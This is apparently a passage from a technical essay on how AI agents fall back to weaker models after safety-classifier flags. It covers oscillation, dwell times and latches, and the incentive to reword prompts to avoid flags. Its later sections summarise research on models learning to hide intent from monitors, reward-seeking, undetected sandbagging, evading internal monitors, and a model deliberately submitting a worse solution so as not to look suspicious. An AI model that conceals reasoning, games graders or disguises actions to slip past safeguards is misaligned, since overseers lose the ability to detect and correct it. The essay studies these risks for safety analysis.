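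The following table shows how much depends on what the fallback model does with its calls. The other numbers stay the same.

| Effect of each fallback call on the error | Primary calls needed after 20 fallback calls | Primary calls needed after 200 fallback calls |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 5% | 4 | 0 |
| None | 14 | 14 |
| Adds 2% | 17 | 51 |
| Adds 5% | 23 | 106 |

A long dwell time helps only if the fallback model can advance the task. Anthropic's API usually keeps a conversation on the fallback model for about an hour after a flag. An agent that makes a call every ten seconds would make about 360 calls in that time. If each call removed 5% of the error, the calls would remove more error than the two switches added. If each call added 2%, the primary model would need about 81 calls to bring the error back to its level before the flag.

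Claude Code stays on the fallback model until someone switches it back, so an overnight job may have only one switch. That satisfies any limit on how often the system switches, but the primary model doesn't run again that night to correct any errors. If the error grows by 2% per call on the fallback model, it doubles every 35 calls for the rest of the night.

Fallback models often seem to make progress. In experiments by Ganz and colleagues, Haiku and Luna passed most of the unfinished tasks they took over. But a pass rate doesn't measure how much each call contributed, and the failures may include tasks on which every extra call made things worse. A model could belong in the top row of the table for one job and the bottom row for another.

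Switching between two unstable modes can also produce a stable system. Suppose one model halves the errors in the code each turn but increases those in the documentation by 20%, while the other does the reverse. With either model alone, one kind of error would keep growing. If the models alternate, both kinds shrink, because each pair of turns multiplies them by 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

### How well does an agent fit the theory?

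These theorems apply to systems that satisfy specific mathematical conditions, and nobody has shown that an agent running on Fable and Opus satisfies them. The table below matches the main quantities to their nearest counterparts in an agent.

| Quantity in the theory | Counterpart in an agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| State | Context, files, databases and running commands | Much of it is text, which has no natural measure of distance |
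| Mode | The active model and its settings | The same model can behave differently on different tasks |
| Switching signal | The classifier's flags and the return rule | Flags depend on text the agent writes |
| *V* | The error remaining in the task | No agreed way to measure it |
| *λ* | Progress per call | It varies and is partly random |
| *μ* | Damage from a hand-over | No known upper limit |
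| Dwell time | Calls between switches | A flag can come at any time |

The biggest gap is *V*, the Lyapunov function. The number of failing tests is an obvious candidate and works well enough as an illustration, but *V* has to be zero only when nothing is wrong. In the payments migration, all the tests could pass while every amount in the table was 100 times too high. The count can also rise when the agent makes progress by writing better tests.

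Liu and colleagues prove that suitable functions always exist for switched systems with a certain kind of bounded behavior. However, their proof constructs each function from the worst outcome over every permitted sequence of future switches. Calculating *V* for the login job this way would require knowing how the job would turn out under every possible pattern of flags, and *V* would be unnecessary if we already knew that.

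The theorems also assume that once the error reaches zero, it stays there in every mode. Agents don't meet this condition. KC and Budathoki found that a model that takes over correct code sometimes breaks it.

Randomness causes another problem, because the error can shrink in a typical run while the average error over many runs grows. Suppose each call has an even chance of halving the error or multiplying it by 1.6, independently of the calls before it. In a typical run of 20 calls, ten halve the error and ten multiply it by 1.6, which leaves it at about 11% of its original size. But the average error over many runs grows by 5% per call and ends up 2.7 times as large, because the error becomes very large in a few runs. The typical run may be the better guide for the login job, which a developer will review in the morning, but the few terrible runs matter more for the payments job.

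The factor *μ* has to cover the worst possible hand-over. A larger *μ* doesn't necessarily make the required dwell time unmanageable. If a switch could multiply the error by 100 instead of 2, the minimum would rise from 6.6 calls to about 44. But no dwell time is long enough if a hand-over causes damage that later calls can't repair, such as the deletion of customer records that have no backup.

Finally, many of the proofs require similar states to behave in similar ways, which text often doesn't do. Changing a progress note from "next, migrate users" to "next, dump all password hashes from users" doesn't alter the database, but it could change which model makes the next call.

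A developer can still use the arithmetic to compare two return rules, as long as they treat *λ* and *μ* as guesses and check whether the answer changes when the guesses do. In the examples above, the result depended most on whether the fallback model's calls reduced or increased the error, and a developer can investigate that without a theorem.

### Models built from real agent runs

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) estimate how agents move between states by treating a run as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. They ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated workplace tasks and gave each step one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has opened, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. An agent that opens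 customer records and then emails them outside the company reaches the violated level, even if each step looks acceptable on its own. The chain never leaves that level, because an action like sending the email can't be undone.

The probabilities come from counting how often agents moved between levels. Agents at the mild level stayed there 74% of the time, moved to elevated 13% of the time and went straight to violated 13% of the time. Their chance of a violation over five steps was 46.3%. Oddly, the chance was only 29.5% for agents at the critical level.

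This is because the pooled figures mix very different tasks. Mild states came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, which ended in a violation every time, while critical states were spread over all four task types. Within research and communication, the five-step risk was 85.1% from the mild level and 96.9% from the elevated level. In coding and system administration, it stayed below 5% from every level. A fallback model's average rate of progress could mislead in the same way if it combined tasks the model handles well with tasks it can't do.

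The researchers also ran a statistical test, which rejected the hypothesis that the next risk level depends only on the current one. Predictions from the current level alone were correct 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. The five levels therefore leave out part of the agent's state, as any short summary of a long conversation probably would.

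On 72 test runs, a monitor based on the model still caught 94.7% of the runs that ended in a violation, with an average warning of 3.7 steps, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the others. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. However, the labels depend mostly on which tools and files an agent used, so an agent that removed the private details before sending an email could still be labeled a violator.

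Dhodapkar and Pishori's result that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation follows from how they designed the chain. Risk in the model tends to build up, and a violation can be reached from every risk level, so the probability of one reaches 100% over an infinite run. The actual runs had at most 25 steps, and only 3% to 4% of the coding and system administration runs ended in a violation.

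*SAFETYDRIFT* covers risk rather than progress on the task, and no run changes models partway through, so it does not estimate *λ* or *μ*. Researchers could extend the method to fallback by adding the active model to the state and estimating separate probabilities for each model and each hand-over. They would need many runs, since even the five-level chain needed about 200 before its predictions stabilized.

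*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the vocabulary of control theory to argue that a generative model used in operations should be judged by whether the whole loop it creates stays feasible, stable and safe over long periods. It distinguishes constraints on what the model generates from structural constraints, such as capacity limits, that must hold throughout the process. In the payments migration, a structural constraint might be that the total value of all payments never changes. A classifier for prohibited topics wouldn't detect a violation. The paper offers a conceptual framework and a research agenda but no measurements, so it doesn't supply the missing proof for agents either.

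### A verified backup and a weaker model

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is control engineering's version of fallback. It is meant for machines whose best controller is too complicated to verify. That controller normally runs the machine. A simpler backup performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over while the machine's state is within a certain region. A decision module continually checks the state and switches to the backup before the state leaves that region.

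Branicky analyzed a similar arrangement in aircraft. One controller follows the pilot's commands, and the other holds the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) at a fixed limit. The system switches between them to get reasonable performance without giving up safety. Engineers had tested the stability of such systems only by extensive simulation, but Branicky proved stability for a realistic set of cases.

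Model fallback is structured like Simplex, but it usually switches to a model that is less reliable for the task, whereas Simplex switches to a more trustworthy controller for the plant. Anthropic sends flagged cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8 because that model offers less help to an attacker. Nobody has verified that Opus 4.8 keeps an unfinished task safe, and Li's tests of lost replies suggest that weaker models may be worse at this.

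The timing also differs. The decision module in Simplex switches while the backup can still recover, but a safety classifier reacts to text, regardless of the task's state. In the payments migration, it fired at an especially bad moment, between the conversion and the note that should have recorded it.

A closer equivalent of the Simplex backup would be a small program that takes over at the flag, completes or reverses the current table's conversion, records the result and stops. Because it does so little, engineers could realistically verify it. The remaining tables would wait until morning, but no payment would be 100 times too large.

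## When does an agent oscillate between models, and what stops it?

An agent oscillates when its return rule keeps returning the task to the primary model while whatever triggered the classifier is still present. The primary model resumes work, the classifier fires again, and the fallback model takes over until the next return. Whether this cycle stops depends on how the classifier's score changes between switches.

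### A score that carries over

Suppose the classifier scores the whole conversation after every call and flags it when the score is above 1.0. Most of the score carries over from one call to the next because the old text is still in the context, and each call adds something of its own:

Primary model: next score = 0.9 × current score + 0.12

Fallback model: next score = 0.9 × current score + 0.03

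These numbers are invented, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how its classifiers weigh old text against new. In this example, the primary model adds more to the score on each call because it writes more detailed security tests. If it kept running, the score would level off at 1.2, where each call adds 0.12 and a tenth of the score, also 0.12, fades. On the fallback model, the score would level off at 0.3.

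A job that starts at zero gets its first flag on call 18. If the task goes back to the primary model as soon as the score is below 1.0, the run settles into a four-call cycle:

| Call in the cycle | Model | Score afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primary | 0.964 |
| 2 | Primary | 0.988 |
| 3 | Primary | 1.009 (flag) |
| 4 | Fallback | 0.938 |

Each four-call cycle includes two switches, which makes 50 switches in every 100 calls. In the earlier dwell-time example, each call removed 10% of the remaining error and each switch doubled it. At those rates, one cycle multiplies the error by 4 × 0.9⁴, or about 2.6, so the job gets further from completion the longer it runs.

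Hysteresis means using a lower threshold for switching back than for switching away. If the task returns to the primary model only when the score is below 0.5, each model makes 13 calls before the next switch (12 from some starting scores). That gives about eight switches per 100 calls, and each 26-call cycle cuts the error by 74%. But the fallback model now makes half the calls instead of a quarter. If each of its calls increased the error by 2%, the error would grow by about 32% per cycle.

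Lowering the return threshold further doesn't help much. At 0.31, the fallback model makes 41 calls per cycle and the primary model makes 15. The primary model never makes more than 15 calls in a row after a return, because its score always starts above 0.3. At a threshold of 0.3 or lower, the task never returns to the primary model. If fallback calls add 2% to the error, no return threshold gives the primary model enough calls to make up for the rest of the cycle.

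Hysteresis slows this cycle but can't end it, because the primary model's score levels off above the flag threshold. Fairly small changes elsewhere can end it by making the score level off below 1.0. This would happen if each primary call added less than 0.10, or if less than 88% of the score carried over. A classifier that recognized ordinary security tests more reliably could reduce the amount each call adds, and removing old text from the context more often could reduce the share that carries over.

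The assumption that the fallback model writes less suspicious text may be wrong for the login job, because Opus 4.8 has to write the same tests with the same attack strings. If each of its calls also added 0.12 to the score, the score would never fall below 1.0 and the task would never return to the original model. If each call added 0.08, the score would level off at 0.8. A return threshold of 1.0 would then still cause oscillation, while a threshold of 0.5 would keep the task on the fallback model permanently.

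### When hysteresis works

Hysteresis helps when the score normally stays below the flag threshold and only noise pushes it above. Suppose each primary call usually adds 0.09, so the score levels off at 0.9. Then one unusual test adds 0.25 and raises the score to 1.06.

If the task returns to the primary model once the score is below 1.0, the fallback model makes one call and the score drops to 0.984. The next primary call then causes another flag if it adds more than about 0.114, which is slightly above the usual 0.09, so ordinary variation between calls could cause several flags in a row. With a return threshold of 0.5, the next primary call would have to add more than 0.55 to cause a flag. The score would then climb back toward 0.9 and stay there until another unusual call.

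With that protection, one odd test leads to 13 fallback calls. A return threshold of 0.9 would reduce that to three, and the next primary call would still have to add more than 0.23 to cause a flag. The gap between the two thresholds should therefore match the size of the noise, since a wider gap only keeps the weaker model on the task for longer.

Anthropic's API gives developers the category of a flag but not the score, so they have only indirect evidence, such as timing, of whether noise caused it. If the flag comes back after about the same number of primary calls each time, the score is probably climbing to a level above the threshold. If the flags come at irregular intervals, noise is more likely.

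Whether the agent oscillates can also change during a job, because some kinds of work add more to the score than others. The blog Rentier Digital reports that Claude's classifier reacted to the vocabulary of debugging an authentication system, but not to long-form writing, document analysis or a three-day planning session. In the login job, the calls after the last security test might add only 0.05 each. The score would then level off at 0.5, and the primary model could finish the job without another flag. If the primary model returned while there were still security tests to write, the cycle would start again.

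### What a fixed dwell time costs

A return rule can also ignore the score and keep the task on the fallback model for a fixed number of calls. Let *p* be the chance of a false alarm on each primary call and *d* the number of fallback calls after each one. On average, there are 1/*p* primary calls per false alarm, so the long-run share of calls on the fallback model is

*d* / (1/*p* + *d*) = *pd* / (1 + *pd*).

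If *p* is 0.05% and *d* is 200, false alarms occur once per 2,000 primary calls, and the fallback model handles 9.1% of all calls. If *p* were 0.38%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, the fallback model would handle 43%.

With a latch, the agent stays on the fallback model until someone resets the latch. If nobody does, the fallback model's share approaches 100% as the job gets longer. The table below shows the average of this share over many jobs when *p* is 0.05%.

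| Length of job | Dwell time of 200 calls | Latch |
|---|---|---|
| 140 calls | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 2,000 calls | 9% | 37% |
| 20,000 calls | 9% | 90% |

For a job as short as the login migration, the two rules have the same effect, because the job ends before a 200-call dwell time is over. The choice between them matters for runs that last for days.

The formula treats false alarms as independent, but a return often brings the flagged text back to the same classifier. Let *r* be the chance that the primary model's first call after a return triggers another flag. The average number of primary calls between stays on the fallback model then drops to roughly (1 − *r*)/*p*, and the fallback share becomes

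*pd* / (*pd* + 1 − *r*).

With *r* at 90%, the share in the first example rises from 9.1% to 50%, and each original false alarm leads to an average of ten stays on the fallback model. If *r* is 100%, the timer acts like a latch, except that it adds a useless attempt every time it expires.

### Timers and latches in deployed systems

Anthropic's documented return rules use timers and latches, and none depends on a classifier score falling. OpenAI's account-level checks are closer to a score-based rule because they depend on how much recent activity looks risky, but they don't change the model. The table below groups the main rules by what ends them.

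| System | Type of rule | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, sticky routing | Timer | About an hour passes, or the API tries the primary model sooner |
| Anthropic's SDK, pinned state | Latch held by the developer's software | The software discards the state |
| Claude Code after a classifier flag | Latch held by the session | Someone selects the primary model again |
| Claude Code after an outage | Switch for one turn | The user sends another message |
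| OpenAI's account-level checks | Extendable timer | Recent activity looks less risky and the period runs out |

Anthropic calls the one-hour rule on its API "sticky routing". After a fallback, the API stores the name of the model that answered and a hash of the conversation's opening. A hash is a short code computed from the text, which lets the API recognize the conversation later without keeping its content.

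Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the fallback will last the full hour. It describes the routing as best effort and warns developers that the API may try the primary model again at any time. The stability results that require a minimum time between switches therefore don't apply here. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether later requests renew the hour.

If the flagged string is still in the history when the hour ends, the classifier will probably block the primary model before it writes anything, and the fallback model will continue the work. For an agent that makes a call every ten seconds, this adds about one failed attempt per 360 calls. Returning to the primary model does more damage if the classifier allows the old string but flags new text a few calls later, because the primary model may by then have started to change the design.

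The pinned state in Anthropic's SDK, a library that developers use to call the API, is an object in the developer's program that records which model accepted the request. Every later request that uses the object goes to that model, with no stated time limit. This prevents repeated blocks even on cloud services where Anthropic's server-side fallback doesn't work. But if the program crashes and restarts without the object, the next call goes to the primary model. If several agents share the object, a flag on one agent's request could move all of them to the fallback model.

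Developers who write their own retry code have to prevent oscillation themselves. Bricken and colleagues advise them to set a separate flag that keeps the rest of the conversation on the fallback model. Neither they nor Anthropic's current guide suggests when to switch back to the original model.

Claude Code's latch is stronger because it can persist through a restart. Anthropic says a resumed session keeps the model it was using when Claude Code saved the transcript. A developer who closes the login job and resumes it later will therefore still be on Opus 4.8, unless they select another model. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, Claude Code doesn't restore the model from the transcript, so the same restart could return the job to Fable.

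The latch can also move a session down twice. A biology flag on Fable 5.1 moves it to Opus 5, and a later cybersecurity flag moves it from there to Opus 4.8. No automatic rule moves it back up. This prevents oscillation within a session, but it also means that after a false alarm the weaker model handles the rest of the session. A developer who runs Claude Code from another program can change the model with the `setModel()` command, so they can add a timer or any other rule for switching back.

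Claude Code treats outages differently. If the primary model is overloaded or unavailable, a fallback model that the user has listed takes over for the current turn, and Claude Code tries the primary model first on the next message. Retrying makes sense because an outage doesn't depend on the text in the context and usually ends by itself. If it hasn't ended, the only result is another failed attempt.

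In an unattended job, though, one turn can last all night, because the agent makes hundreds of calls between the developer's single message and its final answer. If a two-minute outage occurs around call 50 of the login job, Claude Code could leave the remaining 90 calls to the fallback model because no new message arrives. The one-turn rule therefore works like a latch in that job, although in a chat the agent would return to the primary model within minutes.

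The account-level checks that OpenAI runs on GPT-5.6 use an extendable timer, because new risky activity makes the period longer. In a simple version, each flag resets a timer of *d* calls. The checks are then active whenever there has been a flag in the last *d* calls, so their long-run share is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*.

With a flag rate of 0.05% per call and a timer of 200 calls, this share is 9.5%, slightly more than the 9.1% for a timer that flags can't extend. At a flag rate of 1%, the share is 87% instead of 67%, and the average period lasts about 650 calls instead of 200. OpenAI's real criteria are more complicated and it gives no fixed length, but a job full of security tests could keep the checks active until the job ends.

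This timer can be extended because the primary model keeps the task, which gives the classifiers new text to check. Extending it stops someone from sending risky requests throughout a fixed period and regaining normal service at the end, although a patient user can still wait for the timer to expire. A false alarm slows answers but causes no hand-overs.

OpenAI's API has a longer timer for its most capable cybersecurity models. When OpenAI revokes access, the block lasts seven days, according to its instructions for appeals. An agent calling the API every ten seconds would make about 60,000 calls in that time. The block can cover a whole organization if its software doesn't send OpenAI a separate identifier for each user. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review.

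The misalignment monitor for GPT-6 Astra also works as a latch. On the API, OpenAI offers no general way to reset it, so the agent can't cycle between stopping and resuming, but a false alarm ends the conversation permanently.

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, has different rules, described in its *Model failover* documentation. When a model fails, OpenClaw uses a fallback for the current turn only. Versions up to v2026.6.0 could store the fallback as the session's model. If a session still has a stored fallback, OpenClaw now checks every five minutes whether the original model has recovered, and removes the stored fallback once it has.

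OpenClaw also waits longer after repeated failures. When an account hits a rate limit, OpenClaw stops using it for 30 seconds. The wait rises to one minute after a second failure and to a maximum of five minutes after further failures. OpenClaw can therefore resume using the account soon after a short interruption without retrying constantly during a long one. If a developer applied the same timers to a classifier flag that never clears, the agent would still retry the primary model up to 12 times an hour.

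When an OpenAI model refuses a request on cybersecurity grounds, OpenClaw can retry it once on a more permissive model through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for verified defenders. It does this only if it can confirm from its records that the retry won't repeat a tool call or a message. The switch lasts for one turn, so a session with one such refusal in every turn would switch to Daybreak Blue and back each time. If OpenAI rejects the retry because the user isn't authorized, OpenClaw temporarily stops using that model, for ten minutes in its sample configuration.

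### When the flagged text is gone

Most of these rules still apply after compaction or editing removes the text that caused a flag. Claude Code stays on Opus 4.8 after the attack string is gone from the context, and the SDK stays on its pinned model. OpenAI's account-level checks depend on recent activity, so deleting a message from one conversation shouldn't shorten them.

Compaction may reset sticky routing by accident. The API recognizes a conversation by the hash of its opening part, which changes if compaction replaces the early history with a summary. The API will then probably not find its record of the conversation and will try the primary model. That is the right result if the summary leaves out the flagged text.

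The same mechanism can return the agent to the primary model at the wrong time. If the agent's software puts the current time at the start of every request, or deletes old tool results to save space, the opening text changes while the flagged string remains further down. The API could then send every call to the primary model first and get a block each time, which sticky routing is meant to prevent. Anthropic doesn't specify how much of the conversation the hash covers, so developers would have to test whether this happens.

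Compaction will rarely stop the oscillation either, because Fable 5.1 and the current Opus models accept a million tokens by default. The login job in the earlier example added 1,000 tokens per call, so it would need nearly 1,000 calls to fill that space. An agent with a smaller limit compacts more often but also loses detail more often.

Editing the previous message, which Anthropic suggests to users who go back to Fable, has a more immediate effect and works best when a single phrase caused the flag. In the score model, if each call keeps adding 0.12, removing enough text to lower the score to 0.4 gives the primary model 14 calls before the next flag, and clearing the entire history gives it 18. The flags will return if the job still has 30 security tests to write.

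Changing the classifier has a similar limit. After the August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards, an agent that answers ordinary health questions should rarely need a return rule. But Anthropic still deliberately sends virology work to Opus 5, so an agent doing that work would keep getting flagged under any rule that returned it to Fable.

### Logged cases of repeated switching

Public reports describe latching more often than oscillation. In the best-documented case of repeated flags, Hyrax (2026) reports that the classifier fired on Mike Famulare's "hello" in six consecutive sessions. In each session, Claude Code switched models once and stayed on the fallback model. Fable came back only because Famulare opened a new session, which reset the latch.

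If the server name in his context was the cause, disconnecting the server might have helped, but no dwell time or return threshold would have.

MCP Directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code* reports that within two days of the model's launch, Reddit users were asking why their sessions kept "silently switching models". This could equally mean that one session went back and forth or that many sessions each switched once. The second reading matches Claude Code's documented behavior.

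There is a similar record for the earlier OpenAI system. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News user posted a log from February 12, 2026 in which GPT-5.2 had answered a request meant for GPT-5.3-Codex. The user had been working since the morning and noticed the change when Codex slowed down in the afternoon. The log shows one switch and no cycle. A later comment reads "it's back today", which could refer to GPT-5.3-Codex or to the rerouting.

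At that time, the switch applied to the whole account and persisted, though users could reset it by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. That would keep a few false alarms from affecting every request on an account, but it could also make switching more frequent, because each request in a long job might get a different decision.

A rate limit can cause an agent to loop between models even when no safety classifier is involved. In OpenClaw issue 59213, a user reported that the fallback logic correctly chose another model after the primary one hit its limit. A second part of the software then detected that the session wasn't using the configured model and changed it back. The request hit the same limit again, and the cycle repeated. A developer could create the same loop with a classifier by adding code that restores the preferred model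 before every call.

The lack of reported oscillation is only weak evidence that it's rare, because few people would notice it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search for it. They found tasks that moved to Opus 4.8 partway through, but the published accounts don't describe any that moved back. Given Claude Code's latch, none should have moved back unless someone intervened.

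Oscillation is more likely in agents that developers build on the API, where sticky routing expires and custom code can override it. These agents' logs are mostly private. Counting Anthropic's hand-over markers in them would give the number of hand-overs after a flag, but not how long each one lasted, because the marker doesn't appear when sticky routing sends a call straight to the fallback model or when the agent returns to the primary model. To find a cycle, the developer has to record which model answered every call, which the API reports in its usage data, and look for changes in both directions.

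## Does the threat of a downgrade encourage evasion?

A return rule that keeps a task on the fallback model for longer reduces oscillation, but it also makes each flag more expensive, which gives people who depend on the primary model more reason to avoid flags. Suppose a developer expects a request to cause a flag and can reword it first. Let *q* be the chance that the new wording prevents the flag, *c* the cost of rewording, and *L* the value lost in a downgrade. Rewording pays when

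*qL* > *c*.

The invented numbers from the dwell-time example illustrate how *L* grows. Each switch doubled the remaining error and each primary call removed 10% of it, so making up for a switch takes 6.58 primary calls. If each fallback call removes 5%, it makes 0.51 of a primary call's progress less than a primary call would. The table assumes that rewording takes as much effort as five primary calls and that the task later returns to the primary model.

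| Fallback calls after the flag | Loss, in primary calls | Rewording pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7 | 37% |
| 13 | 19.8 | 25% |
| 200 | 116 | 4.3% |
| 360 (an hour, at one call every ten seconds) | 198 | 2.5% |

With an hour on the fallback model at stake, even a wording that works one time in 40 is worth trying.

These figures are for an isolated false alarm. If the same text would cause a flag every time the agent returned to the primary model, rewording it successfully would prevent the whole cycle, so a short dwell time can create the stronger motive to reword. The four-call cycle in the oscillation example loses the equivalent of 342 primary calls per 100 calls the agent makes, compared with 76 for the 26-call cycle with hysteresis. A latch loses 58 in the first 100 calls after the flag. Reducing oscillation therefore gives the agent more reason to avoid a one-off flag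 but can give it less reason to remove a persistent trigger.

The inequality doesn't distinguish between rewording that honestly clarifies the work and rewording that conceals it. Honest clarification gives the classifier more accurate information, such as a comment explaining that the login form must reject the hostile string below it. Concealment makes the same work harder to recognize. If the provider discovers concealment with probability *r* and imposes a penalty *P*, such as closing the account, concealment is worthwhile only when *qL* > *c* + *rP*. A developer who only clarifies honestly shouldn't have to worry about the expected penalty, *rP*.

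These incentives could change the behavior of a model in training, a model mid-task, the operator who writes its prompts, and an outsider who wants the downgrade.

### When does a model have this incentive?

A downgrade doesn't harm a model the way it harms a developer. When Claude Code moves the login job to Opus 4.8, Fable's weights stay the same, and the next session with Fable starts without any memory of the switch. The inequality applies to a model only if training has favored avoiding flags, or if the model is pursuing a goal in its current task and can tell that a flag would interfere with it.

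In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If a classifier runs during training and flagged tasks are passed to a weaker model that scores worse, attempts that avoid flags will score higher on average. Training can then make the model more likely to avoid flags, even if the developer never meant to reward this.

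Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how traits that nobody targeted spread or disappear in this way. Their formalism recovers the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward,

where the covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to earn more. The researchers tested their version on language models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and its estimates closely tracked the changes they measured.

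Suppose 10% of a model's attempts use wording that lowers the chance of a flag from 20% to 5%, and each flag triggers a downgrade that cuts the score from 1 to 0.7. Attempts with that wording score 0.985 on average, and the others score 0.94. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its average score, the share with the safer wording rises to 10.4% after one round of training and passes 50% after 47 rounds. If no attempt had used that wording at the start, its share would have stayed at zero. The score is the same whether the wording avoids flags by being clearer or by being evasive, so training could spread either kind.

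None of this happens if the training environment has no classifier. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes sandboxes in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. It adds that selection continues after training, because customers give the next job to the instance that completed the last one and platforms cut off instances that break rules. A company that compares agent setups by how many jobs they finish overnight might choose the one that triggers the fewest flags without asking how it avoids them.

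### What training experiments have found

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an experiment on penalizing a model for what a monitor detects. The researchers trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, and used another model to read its chain of thought. When they penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model eventually learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but still cheated at a significant rate.

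*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem more generally. A monitor that works well early in training may later stop catching misbehavior, because penalizing what it detects favors whatever it misses. The paper's alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a set of parameters and removes them after training. In tests on small models with simple monitors, this prevented cheating, including kinds the monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

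In these cases, training can produce concealment without the model forming any idea of the monitor. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines models that do represent whoever is judging them. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. It defines a grader as either the system that scores training attempts or a monitor in deployment, which would include a safety classifier.

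To measure this, they trained two copies of the same model on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about the grader. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader also tended to increase over the run in a set of 14 coding evaluations, although the pattern varied between evaluations.

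These results suggest that a reward-seeking model's response to the threat of a flag depends on what it believes the classifier detects. It may avoid dangerous work if it believes the classifier reliably identifies such work, but change its wording if it believes the classifier mainly reacts to certain words. Both the 87% and the 9% came from the same checkpoint, so a strong tendency to please the grader can produce good or bad behavior.

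The effect may not be general, though. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a LessWrong post by vigji, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained on automatically scored tasks becomes a reward-seeker.

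Some theoretical work tries to predict when training will reinforce a trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that analyzes a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. Avoiding flags might become common in the same way if the same classifier runs in every training environment, because the habit would then raise scores on coding, research and writing tasks alike.

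None of these papers reports a test in which the penalty was a switch to a weaker model, so none shows whether the length of the switch matters. The experiments make it plausible that such a penalty could teach a model to conceal things, but they give no estimate of how often it would.

### An agent that sees a refusal

Even an agent that was never trained on flags may treat a refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task. Fallback often removes the chance to work around it. When a classifier stops Fable at call 140 of the login job, Opus 4.8 takes over, so Fable can't try another wording.

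In other arrangements, the agent does learn about the refusal. A main agent in Claude Code receives the refusal message when its subagent fails, and Codex's Auto-review notifies the agent when it rejects a command. Developers can also write loops that add each refusal to the context and ask the model to continue. The agent can then report the problem, skip the step, or look for a safe way to do the work. It can also disguise the same action and try again, which Codex's instruction against substantially similar attempts is meant to prevent.

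OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to circumvent controls or take other destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. But Astra is better at concealing what it does. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Most of this evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade, so it is stronger evidence that Astra can evade monitoring than that it is inclined to.

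A model can also conceal its behavior within a task when there is no downgrade to avoid. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### An operator who rewrites prompts

Operators have the clearest motive for evasion, because they pay for the primary model and lose the work when a job goes wrong. But some rewording is honest. When a prompt is refused because it asks for the model's private reasoning, Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of the agent's actions. This is honest because the operator stops asking for the restricted material and requests something else that meets the same need. If the new request also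 fails, the operator can contact support with the request's ID.

In the login job, the developer could tell the agent to state the purpose of each security test and to use plain, accurate names in its progress notes. That might prevent a flag like the one at call 140, but an attacker could give an agent the same instructions.

*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia et al., 2026) proves that if a harmful run and a harmless run produce the same distribution of observations for a monitor, the monitor's detection rate for the first equals its false-alarm rate for the second, however capable it is. To catch 95% of attackers who produce the same text as honest security testers, it would have to flag 95% of those testers. Information from outside the text, such as a verified identity or a signed authorization, can distinguish the two groups. OpenAI's access program for verified defenders applies this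 principle by basing access on who people are as well as what they write.

Repeated rewording can also turn from clarification into evasion. An operator who writes ten accurate versions of a prompt and keeps the one that passes learns something about what the classifier allows. If the operator reuses that version for a different kind of work, it may no longer be accurate.

### Waiting for a risk score to fall

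Someone who has already raised suspicion may not need to reword anything if the system's record of that suspicion fades. Wu and colleagues studied this with LoopHarness, a control layer introduced in August 2026 that surrounds an unattended agent as it works through a series of tasks. They argue that typical safeguards start afresh with each task, whereas an attacker's progress can carry over in the agent's memory and files.

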